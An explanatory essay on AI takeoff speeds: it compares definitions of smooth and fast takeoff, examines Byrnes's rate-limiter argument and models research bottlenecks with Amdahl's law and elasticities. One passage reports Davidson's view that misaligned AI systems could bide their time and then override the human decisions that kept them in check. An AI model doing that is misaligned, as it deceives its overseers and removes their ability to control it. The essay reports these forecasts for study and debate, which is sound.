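# Does AI progress have to pass through a slow-to-remove rate-limiter? The question behind smooth and fast takeoff

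## What do smooth takeoff, fast takeoff and rate-limiter mean?

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. A *smooth takeoff* would take years and produce many useful intermediate systems. A *fast takeoff* would take from days to about two years, with few or no widely used systems in between. Researchers disagree about how long takeoff would last, and much of the disagreement is about what could hold AI back for years once it had reached human level.

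Vaccine development shows how one slow step can set the pace of a whole process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, used this example in a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. An AI that did the design in an hour would save 23 hours out of many months. Quicker approval would save much more time, until another step, perhaps manufacturing, became the slowest.

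A *bottleneck* is the ingredient whose shortage limits progress at a given moment. People remove many bottlenecks within weeks, and those hardly affect how long a takeoff lasts. A *rate-limiter* is a bottleneck, or a series of them, that takes so long to remove that it determines the speed of the whole takeoff. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a smooth takeoff must have a rate-limiter and that he could not see what it would be.

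### How AI systems improve

Developers make a modern AI model by *training* it. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to examples (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training a model, running it and testing new ideas in experiments all take *compute*, or computing power.

More compute usually gives a better model, but so do better methods. *Algorithmic efficiency*, the usual measure of those methods, is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, collects estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years, the low rate would cut the requirement to a ninth, and the high rate would cut it to one part in 3,600.

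A *paradigm* is a broad family of AI methods. The dominant one is the large language model (LLM), which learns mainly from huge amounts of text. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will come from a different paradigm, one that learns more like the brain does. In 2025, he estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expected LLMs to lead to superintelligence. This disagreement affects how takeoff is defined, because a new paradigm has its own starting point.

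### Where the clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Most of the current argument is about moderate takeoffs.

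Byrnes measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does, when a paradigm first does something that looks like a step towards human-level AI. That could be helping with AI research, opening up large new commercial uses, or simply being visibly intelligent. LLMs had passed that point well before he wrote, but the brain-like paradigm had not. He expects the brain-like paradigm to take between zero and two years to get from there to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might take a system past both points. Because his measure includes the time needed to reach human level, a two-year takeoff by his definition would be shorter by Bostrom's.

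Christiano's test is based on world output rather than intelligence. In the wording that he and Yudkowsky discuss, a takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years. The test is therefore whether the economy goes through a period of extraordinary growth before growing even faster. In the fast takeoff that Christiano describes, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

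Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, but he disliked this description of his view. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% until a superintelligence killed everyone.

Other definitions of takeoff cover different stretches of AI progress. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) starts with AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends with AI that could do all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an "automated coder", an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

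| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | Fast or moderate likely, slow possible |
| Byrnes | A paradigm's first impressive results | Superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do 100% of them | 25% chance of under 1 year, 50% of under 3, 80% of under 10 |
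| AI Futures Project (Eli Lifland's odds) | Automated coder | AI far beyond the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so Davidson's even odds of a takeoff under three years don't cover the period from human level to superintelligence. He separately guesses that this period would last less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

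### Continuous progress can still be quick

A continuous process has no sudden jumps, but it can move at any speed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but the face is still steep. Even assuming no jumps, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 60% to one of under five. Takeoff could be fast because AI that can do every cognitive task might not be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of them, and by then AI would be speeding up its own development.

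A takeoff with many intermediate systems could finish sooner than one with a sudden leap, as the blogger Raemon argued in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). When useful AI arrives step by step, each system can help build the next, whereas in a sudden leap AI does little for AI research until near the end. Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp" and to drop "slow", which suggests there will be more time.

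Small steps in a technology can also have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour before it went critical, it was almost critical, but nobody could have used it as a slightly weaker source of power. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could have a long line of technical predecessors that were never much use to anyone. Christiano thinks a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI will normally come first and will have almost as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be some kind of predecessor but doubts that it will matter much.

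### Research effort and calendar time

A *person-year* is the work one researcher does in a year. Thirty person-years could mean thirty people working for one year or three people working for ten. Converting person-years into a date therefore requires knowing how much labour is available and how much of the work consists of waiting.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, show how far effort and calendar time can come apart. They wrote it to accompany AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and assumed that an AI better than the best human coders arrives in March 2027. They then estimated how long human researchers, working without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips, would need for each later step:

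- About 4 years to reach an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and works much faster (with a 15% chance that this step takes no time at all).
- Another 19 years to reach an AI vastly better than any human at AI research.
- Another 95 years to reach superintelligence.

With AI doing much of the work, their median dates for the same steps are July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028. Fitting nineteen years of human research into the four months from July to November requires research to run at about 57 times the human pace. That is consistent with their estimates of 25 times the human pace when the step begins and 250 times when it ends. But the inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they rely heavily on intuitive judgment, and the uncertainty on the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million. The AI Futures Project has since made its median date for fully automated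 coding roughly three to five years later.

Byrnes also expects a takeoff of two years at most, but he thinks it will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He estimates that the takeoff in AI 2027 requires millions of person-years. The two forecasts give similar lengths of time but differ in the amount of research by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Intelligence and its effects on the world

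Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is about what AI could do, from an impact takeoff, which is about what it changes. He guessed that about three years would separate AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could do all of them. He guessed that going from using AI for 20% of those tasks to using it for more than 95% would take more like ten years, because companies are slow to adopt new technology, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people will be wary of handing over decisions. All of this assumes that AI does what its developers intend. If it doesn't, Davidson expects the impact takeoff to be faster than the capabilities takeoff, because AI systems could bide their time and then override the human decisions that had kept them in check.

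Ajeya Cotra proposed another measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*: how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, fit into one calendar year. Physical technology here includes batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI that has automated its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. On the slower view, AI cannot improve itself at that rate until machines also do the physical work behind it, so the physical world changes earlier and more gradually. Even on the slower view, it takes only a matter of years to get from automated science to an unrecognisable world.

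So a takeoff could be nearly over by Bostrom's definition before Christiano's test registered anything.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people or machines apply to improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement. This relation is true by definition, and using it to make predictions requires assumptions about how the two quantities will change.

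Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract money and talent, increasing the effort spent on improving it. At some point, which he called the crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself. The reading-group guide shows how far an ordinary tool is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is a feedback loop too small to notice.

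Past the crossover the loop is much stronger, but the speed of progress still depends on difficulty. Suppose effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling in equal periods. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down, even with the AI putting all its effort into improving itself.

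Bostrom also described ways the difficulty could be low. One missing insight might complete a system that was otherwise ready, or a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by running on more hardware. A participant in the reading group found the last two possibilities unconvincing, because developers would surely have used the text and the hardware before reaching human level. This objection has held up well for text, since LLMs learned from much of the internet long before they were widely thought to be close to human ability.

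A takeoff can therefore be fast for two different reasons. Byrnes reads forecasts like AI 2027 as saying that AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that effort will grow faster than the difficulty as AI takes over the research. He instead expects AI to be easy to improve once someone finds the right paradigm, so a small team could do the remaining work without help from self-improving AI.

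For a takeoff to last many years, the fraction has to stay small throughout. This could happen because difficulty climbs about as fast as effort, or because useful effort fails to grow when something it depends on is scarce. The amount of labour does not by itself determine the speed of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that their superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but expect overall progress in AI software to be only about 5 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

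## Why would a smooth takeoff need a bottleneck that is slow to remove?

Byrnes argued that a smooth takeoff needs a rate-limiter in reply to Christiano, who thinks developers will use up the easy ways of improving AI before it reaches human level, leaving none to cause a jump afterwards. Byrnes answered that some improvements must be hard, because otherwise nothing would stop AI from reaching superintelligence soon after its first impressive results.

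### Developers use the easy gains first

AI has obvious advantages over people because developers can copy it, run it faster and give it more chips. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that developers will already have used such advantages by the time an AI is as capable as a person. If so, these advantages alone may not make it far more capable. In the passages that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano predicts that designers who want general problem-solving ability will accept a slow or expensive system to get it sooner.

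Suppose one copy of an AI reasons badly, but a thousand copies checking each other's work do as well as one competent person. Developers will run the thousand copies. By the time a single copy can match a person, the group will have been outperforming people for a while. Since developers will already have used copying to reach human level sooner, it can't also produce a leap from below human level to far above it.

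In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares a fast takeoff to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That can happen only if the company has neglected profit for years. Christiano thinks AI companies will make any trivial change that improves their products tenfold as soon as they can. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

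The argument works only if developers have already searched hard for improvements. Yudkowsky described an AI that fails until someone tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time, but not to the leading ones, which have already made the easy improvements. He attributed AlphaGo's sudden success at Go to a large lab, DeepMind, entering a field where individual programmers had held the record. He expected research spending on the AI that transforms the world to be in the trillions of dollars, compared with roughly $10 billion a year in 2021. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending instead jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

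Byrnes's brain-like paradigm might not meet this condition. He expects it to stay an obscure research topic until shortly before superintelligence, so nobody would have spent billions looking for easy gains in it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects developers to try an early, inefficient version on a huge cluster of chips. He thinks this version could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

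### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that an easy, powerful ingredient won't be what holds AI back, because something else will be, but he argues that this can't be true of every ingredient. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2021. He imagined an opponent describing an AI that transforms the economy five years before human-level AI arrives, and asked why nobody would manage to build human-level AI in that time.

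The argument can be set out like this:

1. Takeoff begins when a paradigm first does impressive things. It is smooth only if superintelligence is still years away at that point.
2. During those years, people work hard to improve the systems.
3. If people could quickly supply everything the systems lacked, takeoff would be over quickly.
4. So a smooth takeoff needs something that people take years to supply.
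5. Whatever it is, it can't also prevent the first impressive results, or takeoff would not have begun.
6. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits this description for brain-like AI.

**Conclusion:** the takeoff of brain-like AI probably won't be smooth.

Premise 5 rules out a lot. Byrnes thinks every obstacle he can imagine that would keep brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do. He adds that once researchers understand in outline how the brain works things out, they can consult 100,000 neuroscience papers if they get stuck on the details.

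Premise 2 could fail if people chose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks that would require one group with a long lead and very good secrecy, and that it would add months at best.

Premise 3 is the weak point. Each missing piece could take a short time to supply while all of them together take a long time. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that the rate-limiter could be 10,000 separate things, but he discounts the possibility because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core. Without that belief, the argument shows only that the missing pieces must add up to years of delay, not that any one of them is slow.

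Byrnes asks for an obstacle that would remain after hundreds of person-years of experimentation. A company with 500 researchers does that much work in a year, so an obstacle could meet his criterion and still delay superintelligence by only a few months.

### Counting the obstacles

A few invented cases show how much depends on the number of obstacles and the order in which people can tackle them.

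| Obstacles | With human researchers | With far more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| One, consisting of eight years of waiting | 8 years | 8 years |
| Five in a row, two months each | 10 months | 10 months or less |
| 10,000 separate ones, one person-year each | 10 years with 1,000 researchers | About 5 weeks with the equivalent of 100,000 |
| The same 10,000 in 100 successive rounds, with room for ten researchers on each | 10 years with 1,000 researchers | Still 10 years, unless the AI also thinks faster |

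The single eight-year obstacle makes takeoff long, but perhaps not smooth. If nothing improves until the obstacle is removed, AI progress stalls for eight years and then jumps. A single bottleneck produces a smooth takeoff only if it eases gradually, as a chip shortage does when factories make more chips each year.

Five two-month obstacles make a fast takeoff. Developers meet one bottleneck after another, and the whole series is over in ten months.

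If AI progress means clearing 10,000 small obstacles, takeoff is smooth as long as people do the research. A thousand researchers clear a thousand obstacles a year, so the work takes ten years, and AI gets a little better with each obstacle cleared. But it takes that long only because there are too few researchers. With the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, ten can work on every obstacle at once, and if they divide the work perfectly, they finish in a tenth of a year.

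The change could come partway through. If 1,000 people clear the first 5,000 obstacles and AI then brings the workforce up to 100,000, the first half takes five years and the second 18 days. Christiano expects a more gradual handover, in which an AI that doubles the speed of research comes before one that multiplies it by a hundred. Even so, he suggested to Yudkowsky that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year.

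The bottom row of the table shows what could keep takeoff slow. Suppose researchers can't start on one group of 100 obstacles until they have finished the group before, and no more than ten people can usefully share an obstacle. Then only 1,000 researchers have anything to do at any time, and the other 99,000 make no difference. There are a hundred groups and each takes a tenth of a year, so the work takes ten years. AI that thought ten times faster than humans would shorten this to one year. But if most of the time were spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking wouldn't help much either.

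A takeoff can be smooth without any single slow obstacle. But it will stay smooth after AI takes over the research only if extra labour can't speed up some of the work, or if the research gets harder about as fast as the labour grows.

### Steady progress from fixing the commonest failures

Many small obstacles can also produce very regular progress. An AI might fail at its tasks for many reasons, some common and some rare. Failures that show up only in long tasks are among the rare ones. In each new release, developers fix the most common remaining failures, because those fixes help most.

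For example, if the failures are ranked from most common to rarest, each might be 10% rarer than the one before. If developers fix the top seven in every release, the total failure rate falls each time to 0.9⁷, or 48%, of what it was. If halving the failure rate doubles the length of task that the AI can finish, that length slightly more than doubles with each release. This growth is exponential even though no failure is harder to fix than any other. It could explain the exponential rise that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has measured in the length of the tasks they can complete.

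The result depends on how quickly the failures get rarer. If the tenth most common failure were a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth were a ten-thousandth as common, the failure rate left after *s* fixes would be roughly proportional to 1/*s*. Seven fixes per release would then increase the length by about the same amount each time instead of doubling it.

Progress speeds up in this model if one fix cures many failures at once, or if developers make more fixes per release. With the original numbers, if AI took over the work and made seventy fixes per release instead of seven, task length would grow about 1,600-fold with each release. The steady trend therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress after AI starts making the fixes.

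### Would self-improving AI either stall or explode?

Versions of this dispute go back to 2008. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improves itself will almost certainly either stall or explode. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and this feedback magnifies every small unevenness in its progress. For progress to continue at a moderate pace, improvements would have to get harder at just the right rate to offset the AI's growing ability.

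One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had also called the process too messy for quantitative predictions. If nobody can predict how quickly improvements will get harder, it is difficult to see how anyone could know that the rate needed for a smooth takeoff is unlikely.

A simple equation gives an idea of how narrow the range of feedback strengths that produce a smooth takeoff is. Let an AI's ability *A* grow at the rate *cAᵏ*, where *c* sets the starting pace and *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. In each row below, ability starts out growing at a rate of 35% a year, enough to double every two years if that rate held.

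| Feedback | Kind of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | Slows in percentage terms but never stops | About 177 years |
| *k* = 1 | Exponential | About 20 years |
| *k* = 1.5 | Becomes infinite in finite time | About 5.6 years |
| *k* = 2 | Becomes infinite in finite time | About 2.9 years |

Takeoffs lasting years occupy a wide range in the table, and even growth that formally explodes can take more than five years to produce a thousandfold gain. Both results count against the keyhole. But the times also depend on the starting pace. If ability started out growing ten times as fast, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and exponential growth would produce a thousandfold gain in two years.

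The model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is explosive. According to the summary in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, draws attention to how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. Growth can reach infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite can still be very quick. If each trip took six months, and successive trips multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability would be 1,024 times greater after two years.

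### Hanson's thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, expected progress to come from many small steps. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

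Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a big community of makers and users. He later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that innovation researchers generally find most of the value in many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

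Yudkowsky attributed the failure of Engelbart's team partly to weak feedback. He thought the important factor was how quickly a project's output feeds into its next round of work. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's mind, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning changes the thing doing the research.

Hanson's thousands of insights resemble Byrnes's 10,000 obstacles. If people can find these insights by thinking, a large population of AI researchers could find them quickly. But the insights could still take years if they emerge only as people use a tool in their daily work, because extra researchers would have to wait for the users.

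### One part that lags behind

Bostrom described how a system's performance could jump if one subsystem improves rapidly but adds nothing to overall performance until it passes some threshold. From then on, the whole system improves rapidly too. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), James Fodor objected that this is circular because it assumes that the crucial subsystem improves within days or hours, which is what Bostrom needs to show.

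The objection seems right about speed. An AI might be able to tackle a problem either with a set of narrow tools, which scores 100 and never improves, or with a general reasoner, which starts at 1 and doubles its score every year. For more than six years the reasoner would make no visible difference. Then it would overtake the tools, and the AI's score would start doubling every year. Observers would see progress suddenly pick up, but the AI would still need another ten years to become a thousand times better than the tools. To do it in ten days, the reasoner would have to double its score daily, and Bostrom's example gives no reason to expect that.

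The example does show that a paradigm can improve unnoticed for years, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. Christiano allows for this. He told Yudkowsky that a new paradigm that improves faster can bring very large gains, and that the size of those gains depends on when people switch to it. He was betting that people would switch while the new paradigm was still slightly worse than the old one, which would avoid a leap.

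Fodor also suggested a slow step. A superintelligence would need many specialised parts, and getting them to work together without one dominating or holding up the rest would take a lot of trial and error, though he didn't estimate how much. He was arguing against a takeoff of hours or days, so even if he is right, takeoff could still be over in a year.

### Who has to name the bottleneck?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who expect explosive growth. One bottleneck is enough to slow a process down, so developers must overcome all of the major ones to sustain an explosion. He gives the example of an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. If that part runs *s* times as fast, the whole algorithm runs 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/*s*) times as fast. Even if *s* is a million, the algorithm is only about ten times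 as fast.

That limit is real but loose, since a tenfold speed-up would still turn a ten-year takeoff into a one-year takeoff. It also holds only while the last tenth stays slow. Once everything else is fast, developers have a strong reason to work on the slow part or find ways to need less of it.

The claim Thorstad disputes also differs from Byrnes's. He denies that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this so unlikely that only strong evidence could make it credible. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on sustained acceleration, but his claim that so little work remains is also surprising and needs its own evidence.

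Smooth and fast takeoff both need arguments in their favor. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano, in his essay, treated smooth progress as the default and only found weaknesses in the arguments for a jump. He pointed out that someone could write the opposite essay, with fast takeoff as the default.

Some of Byrnes's readers have proposed rate-limiters. Greenblatt proposes algorithmic efficiency. He expects that the first brain-like systems will need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap will take a while. At the yearly gains collected in *The Closing Window*, closing a thousandfold gap would take a little over six years at the lowest rate (3-fold) and less than two at the highest (60-fold). Those rates describe existing AI, and Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would have less room for such gains because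 it wouldn't depend so heavily on data and compute.

Another reader suggested that the brain might rely on about 20 separate innovations, each hard to find and each making AI somewhat smarter. If researchers had to find them one after another at six months apiece, takeoff would last ten years. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the innovations wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't, so by his definition takeoff wouldn't have started. This answers the objection only if the innovations are of little use separately.

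People who expect a smooth takeoff still need to identify an obstacle that allows impressive results but would take years to remove, even with a rapidly growing supply of AI labour. If they point to a long list of small problems instead, they also need to explain why AI couldn't solve many of them at once.

Byrnes needs evidence that so little work remains. He says himself that nobody knows how the human cortex works and that the dozens of theories about it disagree. Without a list of the parts brain-like AI will need, the fact that he can't think of one that would take years to build is weak evidence that none would.

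## How can one tell what is limiting progress?

Byrnes's description of a rate-limiter in *Foom & Doom 1* can serve as a checklist for candidates. It contains three tests, all of them about research done by people. Since AI may take over much of that research, a candidate also has to pass a fourth:

1. It lets AI systems do impressive things.
2. It keeps them from becoming superintelligent.
3. It is still there after hundreds of person-years of work.
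4. AI researchers can't remove it quickly either.

Byrnes compares a paradigm that hasn't done anything impressive yet to probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. Probabilistic programming does well on a few benchmarks and has some niche commercial uses, but few people see it as a path to human-level AI. An obstacle that kept brain-like AI at a similar stage for twenty years would fail the first test, because it would only delay the start of takeoff, which could still be over in a week.

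Slow training, for example, would probably fail the third test. Byrnes considers whether a training run for brain-like AI might take a year. He thinks researchers would sooner spend a few months speeding up the method than wait that long.

Whether a chip shortage passes the four tests may depend on the AI paradigm. LLMs already do impressive things with existing chips, and hundreds of person-years of programming won't build a chip factory. If superintelligent LLMs would need far more chips, and AI researchers couldn't find a way to manage with fewer, the shortage would pass all four tests. But Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI could learn to think at human level on a single gaming chip. If he is right, a chip shortage wouldn't keep brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent.

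### Doubling one input at a time

To find out whether something is limiting progress now, one can use the marginal test, which is to double that thing, hold everything else fixed and see how much faster progress goes. If doubling the number of chips would make research 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the number of researchers would make it 1.25 times as fast, chips are the tighter constraint.

Economists express the result as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the input doubles the output, and if it is 0, doubling the input leaves output unchanged. In the example above, the elasticities are about 0.68 for chips and 0.32 for researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its model of AI-driven research from elasticities.

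*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, comes close to testing how much additional thinking helps. Its AI researcher normally sat idle while an experiment ran, but in one version it had to keep thinking until the experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments). In that version, its results were 1.38 times as compute-efficient and the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all.

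An input can be large without being a bottleneck. A bakery with twenty bakers and one small oven won't make much more bread by hiring twenty more, even if wages are its largest cost. A second oven might nearly double its output.

The marginal test finds bottlenecks, but not all of them are rate-limiters. The bakery may be able to have a new oven by Friday.

### Why the bottleneck moves

Once the bakery has enough ovens, something else will limit it, perhaps the number of bakers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how quickly this can happen. It is the general formula behind Thorstad's example of an algorithm with one slow tenth. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

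overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent coding and 20 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the coding takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave the 20 days of waiting, so faster coding alone can't make the project more than 5 times as fast.

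The marginal test identifies a different bottleneck once AI takes over the coding. Before that, doubling the speed of coding would save 40 days and doubling the speed of experiments would save 10. Afterwards, doubling the speed of coding again would save less than half a day, while doubling the speed of experiments would still save 10 days. So anyone who measured the bottleneck before the change would have to measure it again.

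If developers halved the waiting as well, the project would take 10.8 days and the overall speed-up would be more than 9.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce growth spurts. If training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by almost half. Progress then stalls unless AI starts improving the other part too. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

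During a spurt, AI progress could look as if it were starting to explode.

### How easily can one input replace another?

Amdahl's law assumes that people can't use more of the fast part to get by with less of the slow part, but in practice they often can. For example, if analysis took almost no time, researchers could plan their experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

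Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that keeps σ constant:

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for research, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

For example, when σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula reduces to *F* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). If compute (*K*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1, effective research effort (*F*) does too. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/*L* approaches zero and *F* approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so adding researchers without adding chips could at most double effective research effort.

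The table shows what happens at other values of σ, with equal weights and the same amount of compute throughout.

| σ | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the output | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | No limit |

A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of research, but the ceiling may be too high to make takeoff slow. If output rose 16-fold and research got no harder, ten years of progress would take seven and a half months. Putting two-thirds of the weight on compute lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.8 from 16-fold to about 5-fold.

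*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same formula to AI research, which it models as many tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and has unlimited compute. If no task could make up for another, research could become at most five times as productive, as in Amdahl's law. With the paper's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 62 times.

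### Why σ is hard to measure

In the column for twice the labour, research output rises 39% if σ is 0.8 and 41% if σ is 1, so a study would have to detect that small difference to tell the two values apart. Yet a σ of 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16, while a σ of 1 implies no ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Forecasting takeoff requires knowing what happens when labour grows a thousandfold or more.

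The true σ might also change as AI progresses. Forethought notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because people need time to reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days. The usual estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI could supply smarter and faster ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

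A formula that fits the past can also give absurd results for extreme inputs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) criticise a common model of research in which enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. They object that even infinitely many copies of a top AI researcher couldn't do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* proposes a different kind of model, but its most important unknown can't be measured yet and has no historical parallel.

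### Budgets, records and experiments

Company budgets offer a quicker way to run the marginal test. If a company spends its research money as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the spending equals its elasticity, because the company would move money between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of research output. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Doubling compute would then multiply research output by about 1.6, and doubling labour would multiply it by about 1.26.

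But budgets reflect what managers believe, and managers who overrate chips will buy too many. Budgets also don't show shortages that money can't fix. If the bakery had no room for a second oven, its accounts would still show most of its money going to bakers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time as well as how companies divide their spending. Time records could show when the bottleneck moves, because the part of the job that AI hasn't sped up should take a growing share of the day.

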